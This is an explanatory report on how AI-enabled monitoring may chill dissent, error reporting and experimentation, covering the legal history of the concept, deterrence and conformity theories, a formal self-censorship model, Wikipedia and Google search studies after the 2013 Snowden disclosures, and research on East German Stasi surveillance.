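# Chilling effects of AI monitoring on dissent, error reporting and experimentation

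## What a chilling effect is and what AI changes

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful or useful conduct because they fear the consequences of being watched, identified or punished. A nurse keeps quiet about a wrong dose, or a citizen decides not to sign a petition, though nobody has forbidden reporting the error or signing. The most common form is self-censorship, which means withholding what one would otherwise have said, but people also stop reading, meeting and trying things out.

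The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American constitutional law. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces it to a 1951 law review article by Paul Freund. A year later Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that a loyalty oath inhibited the teachers at a state university, and in the following years the Supreme Court used the idea to strike down a series of overreaching anti-communist laws. Social scientists took up the idea much later, and they study whether people actually fall silent and why.

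AI monitoring is the use of AI to collect, read, link or score records of what people say and do. Governments, employers and platforms use it, often for purposes that few would dispute, such as catching thieves and intruders. The worry is about everyone else whose records it covers. A system that searches staff messages for stolen data also processes a message calling the chief executive's plan reckless, and the employee who wrote it cannot know what the consequences will be.

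### Where the concept stops

Laws are meant to deter people from doing some things. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) calls this benign deterrence and reserves "invidious chilling" for the loss of activity that the Constitution protects. Workplace monitoring that stops an employee from copying customer records is working as intended. It has a chilling effect if it also stops the employee from warning colleagues about a flaw in the product.

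Some cases, such as whistleblowing, are harder to classify. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The disclosure may break a confidentiality agreement. When it would, whether fear of breaking the agreement does good or harm depends on what the insider knows, and the people who set up the monitoring can't know that beforehand.

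Censorship is different from a chilling effect. In *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action*, Youn (2013) gives the example of a state censor who bans a film. The censor has prevented the screening, and calling that a chill adds nothing. A chill would occur if another director heard about the ban and so never made a film. Chills are hard to study in large part because an unmade film, unlike a ban, leaves no record. Not every discouragement raises a constitutional problem, either. Youn points out that higher stamp prices may stop somebody from writing to a senator, but few people would want a court to strike down the increase.

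Fear of private people, as well as of the state, can chill speech. In Doe v. Reed, a case about a Washington State petition against domestic partnership benefits for same-sex couples, advocacy groups planned to publish the signatories' names in a searchable form online, and the signatories said they feared harassment from private people. Youn observes that hiding the names in such cases protects some speakers but hinders others, because journalists and opponents lose information they would have discussed.

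Disliking surveillance is different from being chilled by it, since a person can hate a camera and behave exactly as before. American courts have relied on this distinction. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), civil rights and anti-war activists sued over the Army's files on protesters. The Supreme Court rejected their suit 5–4, holding that a "subjective chill" was no substitute for a specific harm. According to Askin (2009), in *chilling effect*, the majority thought the plaintiffs were obviously not chilled, because they had put their names to a lawsuit. This is a strange test, because bringing the case counts as evidence against the plaintiff, and people who are chilled are unlikely to sue.

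The Court reasoned similarly in Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), where lawyers and journalists said that the risk of interception inhibited their confidential conversations. They could not show that anyone had intercepted their calls, and the National Security Agency does not tell people when it intercepts theirs. *Chill*, an article in the Texas Law Review, objects that the harm was the loss of conversations that never happened, whether or not anyone was listening.

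The courts are partly right, though. Kendrick (2013), in *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect*, accepts that chilling is real but notes that any claim of it rests on a prediction about what speakers would have done under different conditions. Nobody can observe those conditions, so a researcher who wants to measure a chill has to find a stand-in for them, such as the same people before the watching began or similar people whom nobody watched.

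### Why people hold back

On the deterrence account, people hold back because they weigh how likely punishment is and how severe it would be. Schauer gave the account its standard form, which is roughly as follows. A rule against harmful speech has blurred edges, so a speaker near the edge cannot be sure of being on the right side. Even a speaker who is sure has to allow for a court getting it wrong, and one who wins in court still has to pay for the defence. Anyone who weighs all this sensibly will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", as Justice William Brennan had put it in a 1964 libel case, and will leave lawful things near the line unsaid.

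The argument has held up. Freedom Forum's *Chilling Effect* quotes Justice Elena Kagan in 2023 listing nearly the same fears: misjudging one's own statement, the legal system misjudging it, and the legal bill. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) likewise says that vague restrictions, excessive costs and disproportionate penalties discourage people from speaking. Youn corrects the argument by noting that uncertainty is common in these cases but not essential, because a clear penalty can chill speech too. In the 1950s, for example, veterans in one state knew they would be denied a tax exemption if they refused to swear a loyalty oath.

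Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist, thinks Schauer's account of human behavior is mostly wrong. People often don't know the law, and a large body of experiments suggests that they don't make cost-benefit calculations before they act. Reviews of research on criminal deterrence have found "modest to negligible" effects. People also seem to hold back when they face no apparent legal penalty, as in Penney's own study of Wikipedia reading after the 2013 surveillance disclosures.

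Penney's alternative is the conformity account, which holds that people who feel watched or threatened move toward what they take to be the accepted norm. Penney (2025), in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, attributes this to four things: observation, uncertainty, threats aimed at the individual, and the power of whoever is behind them. Their effects add up, so a person who faces several at once conforms more than a person who faces one. Some of this conformity is unconscious. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, compares it to people queuing at a crowded bus stop without a sign telling them to, and reports that Penney ranks personal threats as the most chilling condition.

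In many situations, evidence cannot separate the two accounts because they predict the same thing. A warning letter with someone's name on it should silence that person under either account, since it raises the apparent odds of punishment and also feels personal.

The deterrence and conformity accounts make different predictions when people don't expect to be punished. If an employer promises never to discipline anyone for what turns up in chat logs, and the staff believe it, the chill should vanish on the deterrence account, but a good part of it should remain on the conformity account because a powerful party is still watching. The accounts also differ about what people do instead of speaking freely. The deterrence account predicts that they stay silent, while the conformity account predicts that they voice approved opinions. Penney adds that where the group's norm is extreme, frightened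 people will talk in more extreme ways.

That last prediction is both a strength and a weakness, because a theory that can explain silence, agreement and shouting will fit any behaviour unless somebody establishes the norm first. Penney's use of the criminology is also questionable, since evidence that prison terms do little to deter offenders may not apply to an accountant with a mortgage, who seems much more likely to think about consequences before sending an email. Penney does keep part of deterrence theory, which the 2022 article combines with social theory to predict how large a chill will be.

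### The arithmetic of silence

In a hypothetical example of the deterrence account, speaking up is worth 5 units to someone, and punishment would mean a loss of 100. If the chance of detection is 2% and punishment always follows detection, the expected loss is 2, so the person speaks. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss is 20, and the person keeps quiet. The person stops speaking once the chance of detection passes 5%, even though the rule, the penalty and the person's opinion stay the same.

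If only one in five detected remarks leads to punishment, the expected loss at 20% detection falls to 4 and the person speaks again. Limits on what the watcher may do with a discovery can therefore offset the effect of a large rise in detection. If the person instead doesn't know whether the chance of detection is 2% or 20%, and treats the two as equally likely, the average is 11%. The expected loss is then 11, so the person stays silent even if the true chance is 2%.

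Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, build this trade-off into a full model. On one side is an authority, which could be a government, a company or a platform. On the other is a population of people who may want to express dissent, meaning open disagreement with those who hold power over them. Each person has two traits:

- desired dissent, δ, from 0 to 1
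- boldness, β, the weight the person gives to acting on that desire as against avoiding punishment

The authority has three settings:

- tolerance, τ, the level of dissent up to which it leaves people alone
- severity, ψ, how hard it punishes
- surveillance, ν, from 0 to 1

A person picks a level of expressed dissent, a, no higher than δ. The authority observes it with probability

ν + (1 − ν) × a

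which means that loud dissent is easier to spot than quiet dissent even where surveillance is weak. The person's payoff is β × (1 − δ + a), minus any punishment.

People whose desired dissent lies within the authority's tolerance do as they like. For everyone else the best response depends on how the authority punishes. Under uniform punishment every observed infraction costs the same ψ, so half measures are pointless. The person either retreats to τ or goes all the way to δ, and going all the way pays only if

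β × (δ − τ) > ψ × (ν + (1 − ν) × δ)

A person deciding whether to express more dissent weighs the value of doing so against the expected punishment. Among equally bold people, those with the strongest desire to dissent may defy the authority, while those with a moderate desire censor themselves.

Proportional punishment turns this around. Here the penalty is ψ × (a − τ), so a small infraction is both hard to spot and cheap if spotted. Mild dissenters say what they think, and strong ones tone themselves down to a ceiling of

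½ × (τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ))

In an example with invented values, tolerance is 0.2, severity is 2 and boldness is 1. The ceiling is 0.35 when surveillance is zero and about 0.29 when surveillance is 0.2. By the time surveillance reaches 0.4, the formula gives a value below the tolerance, so the person says only what the authority already permits.

When surveillance is perfect (ν = 1) and punishment is proportional, whether people self-censor depends only on their boldness (β) and the severity of punishment (ψ). If β is at least ψ, they express all the dissent they want to. Otherwise, they reduce it to τ. Under uniform punishment, how strongly they want to dissent (δ) still matters, because a person under perfect surveillance defies if β × (δ − τ) exceeds ψ.

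In the model, the authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, monitoring everything, and threatening punishment harsher than anyone could bear. It then never has to punish anyone. An absence of disciplinary cases is therefore weak evidence that people feel free to speak, since the harshest and the most relaxed regimes in the model both produce none.

Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts one setting at a time, keeping each change that lowers its costs. In one run with 100,000 people, it first loosened until it allowed all dissent, because punishing nearly everyone was too costly. It then gradually tightened until, by round 5,000, it had suppressed almost all dissent. When the population was bold enough and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never ended up suppressing it.

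The model leaves out a good deal. Its authority gains nothing from hearing bad news, so it describes a hospital or an engineering firm poorly. The authority also never punishes anyone who stays within its tolerance, so the model does not directly cover Schauer's innocent speaker facing a mistaken court, although people can misjudge where the tolerance lies. Daymude and colleagues leave conformity to future work, and they use real-world cases to illustrate the model rather than test it. One case is the fall in Wikipedia reading that Penney cites against the deterrence account. Daymude and colleagues interpret it as what a calculating population would do after learning that surveillance had increased. Readers may well have feared being put on a list more than being prosecuted, but a deterrence calculation can include that harm too. Penney's objection therefore seems to apply more to Schauer's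 narrow version, which counts only legal harm, than to the deterrence account as a whole.

### What AI adds

Agencies and employers used to be able to store everything but read almost none of it, because reading took people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in use in countries from the United States to China and describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. This change moves the invented speaker from 2% to 20%. Surveillance tools have also become easier to build. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool meant to find human rights demonstrations on social media. OpenAI attributed the accounts to China.

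AI also makes it easier to combine scattered records into one. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system, reportedly links government ID cards to people's physical characteristics, and the Sharp Eyes programme combines cameras, licence-plate recognition and maps. Sania and colleagues found a related pattern across their cases, in which authorities used administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment. This is called secondary use, which means using monitoring data for something other than its original purpose.

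Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, did the same with holiday and party photos. It copied billions of photographs from social media and sold police the ability to identify people by their faces. Penney describes the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020 dozens of police officers surrounded Ingram's apartment, supposedly over the use of a megaphone at a protest months earlier. Officers outside were looking at a facial identification report containing a picture posted to Ingram's Instagram account the day before. The charges did not stick, but Ingram has since toned down the campaigning. The police confirmed that they had used facial recognition but would not say how, so Penney only infers, though reasonably, that it helped them find Ingram. It is also hard to say how much of the fear came from the software rather than the officers at the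 door.

AI makes old records more useful to investigators, who can now search ten years of email by asking a question in plain words. Youn had already written in 2013 that technology had made speech easy to access and practically indelible. Someone who wrote a rash message in 2015 judged the risk by the conditions of the time, but someone who writes one now has to guess what the tools and the management will be like in 2036. Deleting the records helps with that uncertainty, while a promise of good behaviour from the current management does little.

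AI also lets the watcher estimate what people may intend or feel, as well as track what they said. Hussain describes a National Security Agency programme, SKYNET, that analysed communication metadata from 55 million people to estimate each person's probability of a link to terrorism. Iranian government agencies have reportedly used sentiment analysis to gauge public attitudes. The Chinese policing platform checks for behaviour that it treats as a sign of instability, and officials have sometimes acted on uncertain scores. Avoiding a bad score is much harder than avoiding a forbidden word when nobody outside knows what goes into the score. The obvious strategy is to be as ordinary as possible in every respect, as the conformity account would predict.

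Finally, an AI system that reads more messages than a human team makes more mistakes, even at the same error rate. Suppose again that a human team reads 1,000 messages a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, so security wrongly visits one person a day. An AI system with the same error rate that reads a million messages a day would send security to 1,000 people. Hussain cites high false-positive rates for live facial recognition in Britain and the mistaken arrest of a Black man in the United States after a bad match. Human review is supposed to catch these errors, but Sania and colleagues found that the people operating such systems often failed to follow the review procedures. Their study uses public documents and press reports and does not measure whether anyone stopped speaking out as a result.

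Cheap reading, data linking and searches of old records mainly raise the chance of detection. Inference and error mainly raise uncertainty, because people can no longer tell which lawful acts might count against them. Linking and old records also add some uncertainty, because people never learn where their data will end up. These effects are not inevitable. If those doing the monitoring kept to a clear, published rule, a system that applied it more accurately than a tired human reader would reduce Schauer's problem, and people who clearly complied with the rule would have less to fear than before.

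Within organisations, people's willingness to speak up depends a good deal on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors, ask questions and disagree without being punished or humiliated. The term, popularised largely by the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson, describes roughly the condition that a chilling effect destroys.

This report considers chilling effects on three kinds of conduct: speaking out, error reporting and experimentation. In each, the person who takes the risk gets only a small part of the benefit. Speaking out covers both dissent and whistleblowing. It may be worth far more to everyone else than to the speaker, but the speaker weighs only their own gain against the risk. Error reporting means telling an organisation about one's own or others' mistakes and near misses so that it can learn from them. Monitoring could discourage this, but it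 could also encourage it, because someone who knows that the record will reveal a mistake anyway has less reason to hide it. Experimentation includes unconventional research, which has a high chance of failure or disapproval and a small chance of a large result. Most such attempts fail, and a complete record includes every failure.

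## Wikipedia and search use after the 2013 surveillance disclosures

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian and the Washington Post published the first stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA). The stories revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and obtaining data from big internet companies through a programme called PRISM. Reports over the following months described the monitoring of emails, online chats and browser histories.

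The June 2013 disclosures gave researchers something close to a natural experiment, because public awareness of the surveillance jumped while the surveillance itself, which had been running for years, did not suddenly expand. By 2014, according to a Pew survey, 87% of US adults had heard something about the government collecting information on calls, emails and other online communications. So if people began avoiding certain topics in June 2013, the most likely reason is that they had learned someone might be watching, unless something else happened at the same time. Most of the argument about these studies is over that possibility.

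### Terrorism articles on Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people stopped reading Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious to a government. To avoid hand-picking articles whose views happened to fall, Penney used a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had published and used to monitor social media. Penney took the English-language article for nearly every keyword under "terrorism". The 48 articles drew over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Some are on obviously alarming topics, like "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", but others, like "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment", are not.

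To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 people on a crowdsourcing site to rate them from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average rating was 1.95 for the chance of getting into trouble with the government, and 2.62 for the chance of avoiding the topic if the government was known to be monitoring. Penney treats the second figure as a sign of avoidance, but it is on the "unlikely" side of the scale. Avoidance ratings varied widely by topic, from 3.46 for improvised explosive devices to 2.07 for Nigeria.

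Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million after them, or about 19%. That comparison ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney also ran an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it:

views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since the event

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the immediate jump or drop. β₁ is the monthly trend beforehand, and β₃ is the change in that trend.

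The Wikipedia article on Hamas usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. Because these spikes complicate the analysis, Penney reports the results with and without that article. The table also shows results for the 30 most sensitive articles and three comparisons.

| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views | Share of May 2013 level | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
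|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −995,085 | −34% | +47,038 | +11,521 |
| 47, without Hamas | −693,617 | −24% | +41,421 | −26,092 |
| 30 most sensitive | −225,867 | −26% | +26,130 | −12,030 |
| 23 on domestic security | −90,921 | about −20% | +3,090 | −3,932 |
| 34 on infrastructure | −12,721 | −2% | −11,080 | −8,648 |
| All of English Wikipedia | −1.54 billion | −15% | +114 million | +67 million |

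Views dropped immediately after the disclosures whether or not the Wikipedia article on Hamas is included, but the lasting decline appears only when it is excluded. With the article included, views crept back up after the drop, and the change in trend was not statistically significant. Excluding it is reasonable, since a war explains its two spikes, but Penney's suggestion of a long-term and possibly permanent chill depends on that exclusion.

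Total views of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that June. Penney subtracts this from the drop for the 47 articles, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points. That is a fairer estimate of the possible chilling effect than 24% or 34%.

The domestic security articles are the closest comparison. They come from the same DHS document and probably attract similar readers, but looking up a topic like the Coast Guard shouldn't worry anyone. Penney describes their drop as not statistically significant, but the published regression table gives a p-value of 0.010, significant by the usual standard. Ordinary regressions understate uncertainty when neighbouring months resemble each other, a pattern called autocorrelation. After Penney corrects for this, the security drop shrinks to 7% and is no longer significant, while the drop for the sensitive articles stays at 25%.

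Even so, one significant drop and one insignificant drop don't prove that the two drops differ. A rough calculation from the published standard errors, treating the groups as independent, gives a corrected gap of 18 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, which is short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The uncorrected trends after June differ more clearly. The security group is also an imperfect control, because it includes "Espionage" and "Central Intelligence Agency", which people may well have looked up because of the Snowden story.

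The equation also has no term for the time of year. Students use Wikipedia heavily, and in June many of them stop writing essays on topics such as nationalism or Pakistan. The comparison groups account for some of this seasonal dip, but only if students read those articles as much as they read the terrorism articles.

### The dispute in court

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 and used Penney as an expert witness. The Justice Department hired a statistician to challenge Penney's analysis. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, examined each article separately and found that monthly views peaked before May 2013 for 35 of the 48 and after the disclosures for 11. If readers' interest had been growing until the Snowden stories frightened them off, one would expect the articles to peak in May, but only two did.

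This objection is weaker than it looks, because a single busy month can set an article's peak, whatever happens to its readership later. Counting the two that peaked in May, 37 of the 48 articles peaked before June 2013. Chance alone would put about 26 there, since 17 of the 32 months came before the disclosures. Salzberg accepts that many of the articles had more readers in 2012 and early 2013 than later. The two experts disagree about when the decline began and why.

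Another of Salzberg's criticisms is mistaken. Salzberg argues that about 95% of the monthly totals should have fallen within the 95% confidence band around Penney's trend lines, but only half did. This kind of band shows the uncertainty about where the trend line is, so individual months will often fall outside it.

The news is a bigger problem. Total views of the 47 articles peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and people search more for terms like these after an attack. A spike so close to the end of the first period tilts the "before" line upwards, so the model predicts too many views for June. It also makes the return to normal look like a drop. Some of the decline that looks like fear could be readers losing interest in the bombing.

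Penney (2019) responded in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* by comparing models that placed the break in March, April, May or June, and argued that the comparison refuted the bombing theory. But this comparison can only show which month fits best. If interest in the bombing took until June to fade, June would fit well even without a chilling effect.

Penney also pointed out that Salzberg had illustrated the case with Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, which raters found among the least sensitive topics. Views of the four most sensitive articles (improvised explosive device, dirty bomb, car bomb and ammonium nitrate) did rise until June 2013, drop abruptly and then decline. This fits a chilling effect, which should be strongest where readers had most to fear. But a bombing would also increase views of these articles. "Ammonium nitrate" had 138,363 views in April, when a Texas fertiliser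 plant that stored the chemical exploded, compared with an average of 49,316 in the months on either side. Penney replaced the April figure with the average and still found a significant drop in June, so the explosion alone doesn't explain that article's drop.

Salzberg's best evidence is about how long any chill lasted. Salzberg used page views up to November 2018, with a ten-month gap in 2014 and 2015, and found no long-term decline from the level before the disclosures. Any readers frightened away in 2013 seem to have come back. Salzberg also notes that nothing in the data ties the drop to Upstream, the NSA programme that Wikimedia was challenging. That mattered for the lawsuit, but it matters much less for whether surveillance chills reading. The lawsuit ended in February 2023 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

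The Wikipedia data are consistent with a chilling effect that cut views of alarming articles by perhaps a tenth for about a year. They are also consistent with a smaller effect combined with the summer dip in traffic and the aftermath of the Boston Marathon bombing.

### Google searches in eleven countries

Unlike the Wikipedia study, a study of searches can compare countries. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) examined 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners, using weekly Google Trends data for the whole of 2013. The terms came partly from the DHS list and included neutral ones for comparison. Independent raters scored each term on whether it might get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend. Tucker described the method in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

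In the United States, searches for terms that raters thought might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. In a later version of the paper, the fall was roughly 10%, so the estimate depends heavily on how the study was set up. According to Priceonomics, Americans searched for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment" as much as before, while people abroad searched for them less.

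The American result fits fear of the government in particular. If people had only been spending less time online, or searching less because it was summer, embarrassing searches should have fallen too. The foreign result is harder to interpret. Few people in other countries could have expected the US government to punish them for an embarrassing search, so a general loss of trust in Google may explain the result there.

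The effect is small, a drop of one search in twenty. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, called it "small but definite" and objected to headlines claiming that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The Intercept (2016) still exaggerated the effect, citing the study as a demonstration of how mass surveillance "crushes free expression and free thought".

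Google Trends also limits what anyone can conclude, because it reports a term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, and gives no raw counts. Total searching was growing, so the index for "jihad" would fall even if people searched for it as often as before. The neutral terms help only if they grew at the same rate as the sensitive ones would have without the disclosures. IZA World of Labor adds that Google describes its method poorly and that the meaning of a keyword can change over time. Some users may also have moved their sensitive searches to another search engine, which would show that they disliked being watched, but they would have lost no information.

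The data stop in December 2013, and other evidence suggests that reactions faded. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014. Behaviour changed straight after the disclosures, but the changes "faded quickly". Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA* shows that searches about the NSA also spiked and soon fell, though they settled at about twice their earlier level. However, Preibusch measured whether people took steps to protect their privacy, and someone who stops using Tor may still avoid reading about car bombs.

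### Asking people directly

Surveys give much larger numbers. In 2013, PEN America, an association of writers, asked its members about surveillance, and 28% said they had "curtailed or avoided" certain online activities for fear of it. Pew later found that 25% of Americans who knew about the surveillance had changed how they used technology.

People tend to exaggerate their concern for privacy when a researcher asks about it. Social scientists call the mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do the "privacy paradox", and it is a good reason to prefer page views to questionnaires. In a survey of writers concerned about free speech, those who feel strongly about surveillance are also the most likely to reply. Writers have more occasion than most people to research awkward subjects, so even if their answers are accurate, they may not generalize to everyone else.

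In March 2014 Penney surveyed 1,212 American internet users from a crowdsourcing site. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, gave them hypothetical situations and asked whether each would make them more or less likely to speak or write about certain topics online:

- After personally receiving a legal notice about something they had posted, 75% said they would be less likely to.
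- Under government surveillance, 62% said so.
- Under a vague law against cyberbullying, 39% said so.

Younger people and women were more likely to be chilled and less likely to defend themselves. Some respondents said they would hold back even if only a friend had received a legal notice. But the cyberbullying law also seemed to make women more willing to share things, presumably because they expected less abuse. Rules and monitoring that restrain harassers can therefore increase speech as well as reduce it.

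These are predictions about hypothetical situations, so their absolute size deserves little trust. The Wikimedia Foundation nevertheless reported in its slides on the study that 78% of American internet users "said government surveillance chills their online speech", presenting predictions from a crowdsourced sample as a fact about the whole country. The ranking of the scenarios is more believable than the percentages, because people who exaggerate probably do so about every scenario.

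The ranking also bears on AI monitoring. In 2013, someone reading about dirty bombs could reasonably assume that no official would ever notice. The legal notice was more frightening because it named its recipient, and AI monitoring can frighten people in the same way by singling them out. If the ranking is right, the small effects in the Wikipedia and Google data may understate what happens when people think a machine reads everything and can report them by name. But people have also had more than a decade to get used to being watched, which would tend to weaken the effect.

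An experiment can reduce the influence of news and seasons on the results, because the researcher decides who gets reminded of surveillance. Elizabeth Stoycheff did this in 2016, showing participants a fictitious Facebook post about US air strikes against the Islamic State and asking how willing they would be to express an opinion on it. People who thought they were in the minority tended to keep quiet, and this tendency was stronger among those who were aware of surveillance and believed it was necessary. This fits the conformity account, because people who approve of surveillance presumably don't expect it to hurt them, yet their willingness to speak depended most on what others thought. But Stoycheff measured stated willingness to comment, which has some of the weaknesses of a survey answer.

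Other experiments have found weaker effects. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert reported in 2013 that the risk of embarrassing exposure online did little to make participants behave alike, and they concluded that legal scholars had overstated the danger. However, their participants chose whether to accept publicity, so those who accepted it may have been conformists already. Psychologists have also tested whether a picture of a pair of eyes makes people behave better. Some found that it did, but others could not replicate effects on moral judgement. A picture of eyes is also a poor substitute for NSA surveillance, because it can't keep a record or punish anyone.

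### The sceptics' case

The legal scholar Kendrick objected that any claim of a chill rests on a guess about what people would otherwise have done. Kendrick also called the evidence "flimsy" in 2013, before most of these studies existed. The studies partly answer this criticism because they test a prediction that could have failed, namely that traffic to particular articles or the number of particular searches would drop at a particular time. But they still rely on a guess, which in Penney's study is that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line after May 2013.

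The law professor Sklansky thinks everyday life refutes the "stultification thesis", Sklansky's name for the idea that surveillance damages independent thought, robust debate and intimate friendship. People post enormous amounts of personal detail online, employees keep emailing although their employers can read the messages, and young people, who grew up under digital surveillance, seem more expressive and experimental than their parents. Eric Posner of the University of Chicago argued similarly that Americans had not become less politically active in the twelve years of growing surveillance after 2001, and that political debate was as lively as at any time since the late 1960s.

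Penney answered both in *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*, a post for CITP, a research centre at Princeton. Penney thinks they suffer from an "Orwell effect", in which they expect surveillance to produce the world of *1984* and overlook smaller harms when it doesn't. This is partly fair. The fact that employees send email doesn't show which emails they decide not to send. Young people can share a great deal and still hold back more than any other group, as they did in Penney's survey, because those who share most have most to withhold.

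Another weakness in Posner's argument is that for much of those twelve years the public knew little about what the NSA was doing, and surveillance can't chill people who don't know about it. The period that would test the claim began with the disclosures in June 2013.

But anyone who wants to believe in a chill can call its effects "subtle", and then no amount of lively debate could count as evidence against it. Sklansky and Posner do establish an upper limit on the effect. The disclosures did not silence the American public, and claims that mass surveillance crushes free thought are wrong for the United States in those years. A 5% fall in sensitive searches is well within that limit. It could mean that everybody searched slightly less or that a small group stopped altogether, and totals from Google or Wikipedia don't show which. Losing a few searches by the idly curious would do society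 little harm, but the harm would be much greater if the people who stopped were journalists or researchers working on terrorism.

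## Life under state surveillance in East Germany, Zimbabwe and Uganda

The readers who avoided alarming Wikipedia articles in 2013 had learned about the surveillance from the news, and few of them had ever suffered for what they read. Studying them can show whether news of surveillance makes people more cautious, but not what happens to people who live under it for decades, know somebody whose career it ended, and have to guess which of their friends is an informer. East Germans lived like that from 1950 until the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Because the surveillance then stopped abruptly, researchers could follow the same people for another twenty years and see whether the effects outlasted it.

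### Counting the informers

East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s. The informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. The regime used what it learned to keep students out of university and block promotions, and it often also punished a suspect's relatives.

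*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines whether people from places with more informers fared worse after the East German regime fell. Lichter and colleagues used surviving Stasi files to calculate the share of each county's population who actively spied as informers, averaged over 1980 to 1988. The mean share was 0.38%, with a range of 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. In a county of 50,000 people, the mean equals 190 informers and one standard deviation equals 70. The outcomes came from a long-running German household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. Lichter and colleagues assigned each person to the county where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

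Simply comparing counties would be misleading because the Stasi chose where to recruit. Across all counties, people from the more heavily watched ones trusted strangers slightly more, perhaps because the Stasi concentrated on places where civic life was already lively.

To get around this, Lichter and colleagues used a quirk of East German government. Berlin decided nearly everything centrally, but each district's Stasi office chose its own surveillance strategy, and some were more zealous than others. Two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore have similar economies and histories but different numbers of informers. The basic equation is:

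outcome = β × informer density + pair baseline + controls

The pair baseline is a separate constant for each pair of neighbouring counties, so β reflects only differences between neighbours. Informer density differed by an average of 0.15 percentage points between neighbours across a district border and 0.12 points between neighbours in the same district, so much of the variation had local causes. To exclude these causes, Lichter and colleagues predicted each county's density from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted part. For example, the other counties might average 0.5% on one side of a border and 0.3% on the other. A rebellious pastor in one of the two border counties wouldn't affect that gap, which comes from how the district offices worked.

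The method fails if districts differed in some other way that affected trust or income. This is less likely because districts had no legislative powers. Pre-war differences between neighbouring counties in unemployment, self-employment and election turnout were also not significantly related to later informer density, although these checks are too imprecise to rule out a modest relationship.

The table gives the estimated effect of one standard deviation more informers.

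| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Political interest | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Years of education | −0.28 |
| Share of time unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | −1.6 percentage points |
| Monthly income of those in work | −€84, or about 5% |

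The evidence is stronger for political interest than for trust. Political interest is lower in heavily watched counties whichever way the counties are compared. The effect on trust is small and becomes statistically significant only after Lichter and colleagues add control variables to their comparison of neighbouring counties.

Political interest and engagement were already lower in the first years after reunification, as was turnout in the 1990 elections. The shock of finding a friend's name in a Stasi file can't explain these early differences, because East Germans could not read their own files until 1992. The gaps in income and unemployment opened only in the mid-1990s. Effects were smaller among respondents' children, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime.

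### From distrust to lower incomes

Lichter and colleagues think that surveillance damaged trust and civic engagement, and that this damage later made people poorer. This is plausible because employers have to trust staff whose work they cannot fully check, and customers often have to trust sellers enough to pay before they receive anything. People who expect to be treated unfairly after they finish their education also have less reason to spend years studying.

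Lichter and colleagues tested whether surveillance makes people poorer mainly by making them less trusting. If it does, the economic effects should shrink after adjusting for trust, political interest and similar measures. The effect on education almost disappeared and the effect on unemployment fell by more than half, but the effect on income fell only from about 5.5% to 4%. The survey asked about trust in strangers only in 2003 and 2008, by which time a decade of unemployment could have made people less trusting. Lichter and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

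They also calculate that the Stasi could account for up to half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This claim is much weaker than the others because the study compares counties with more and fewer informers, and every county had some. To estimate incomes with no informers, the calculation extends a straight line well beyond the data.

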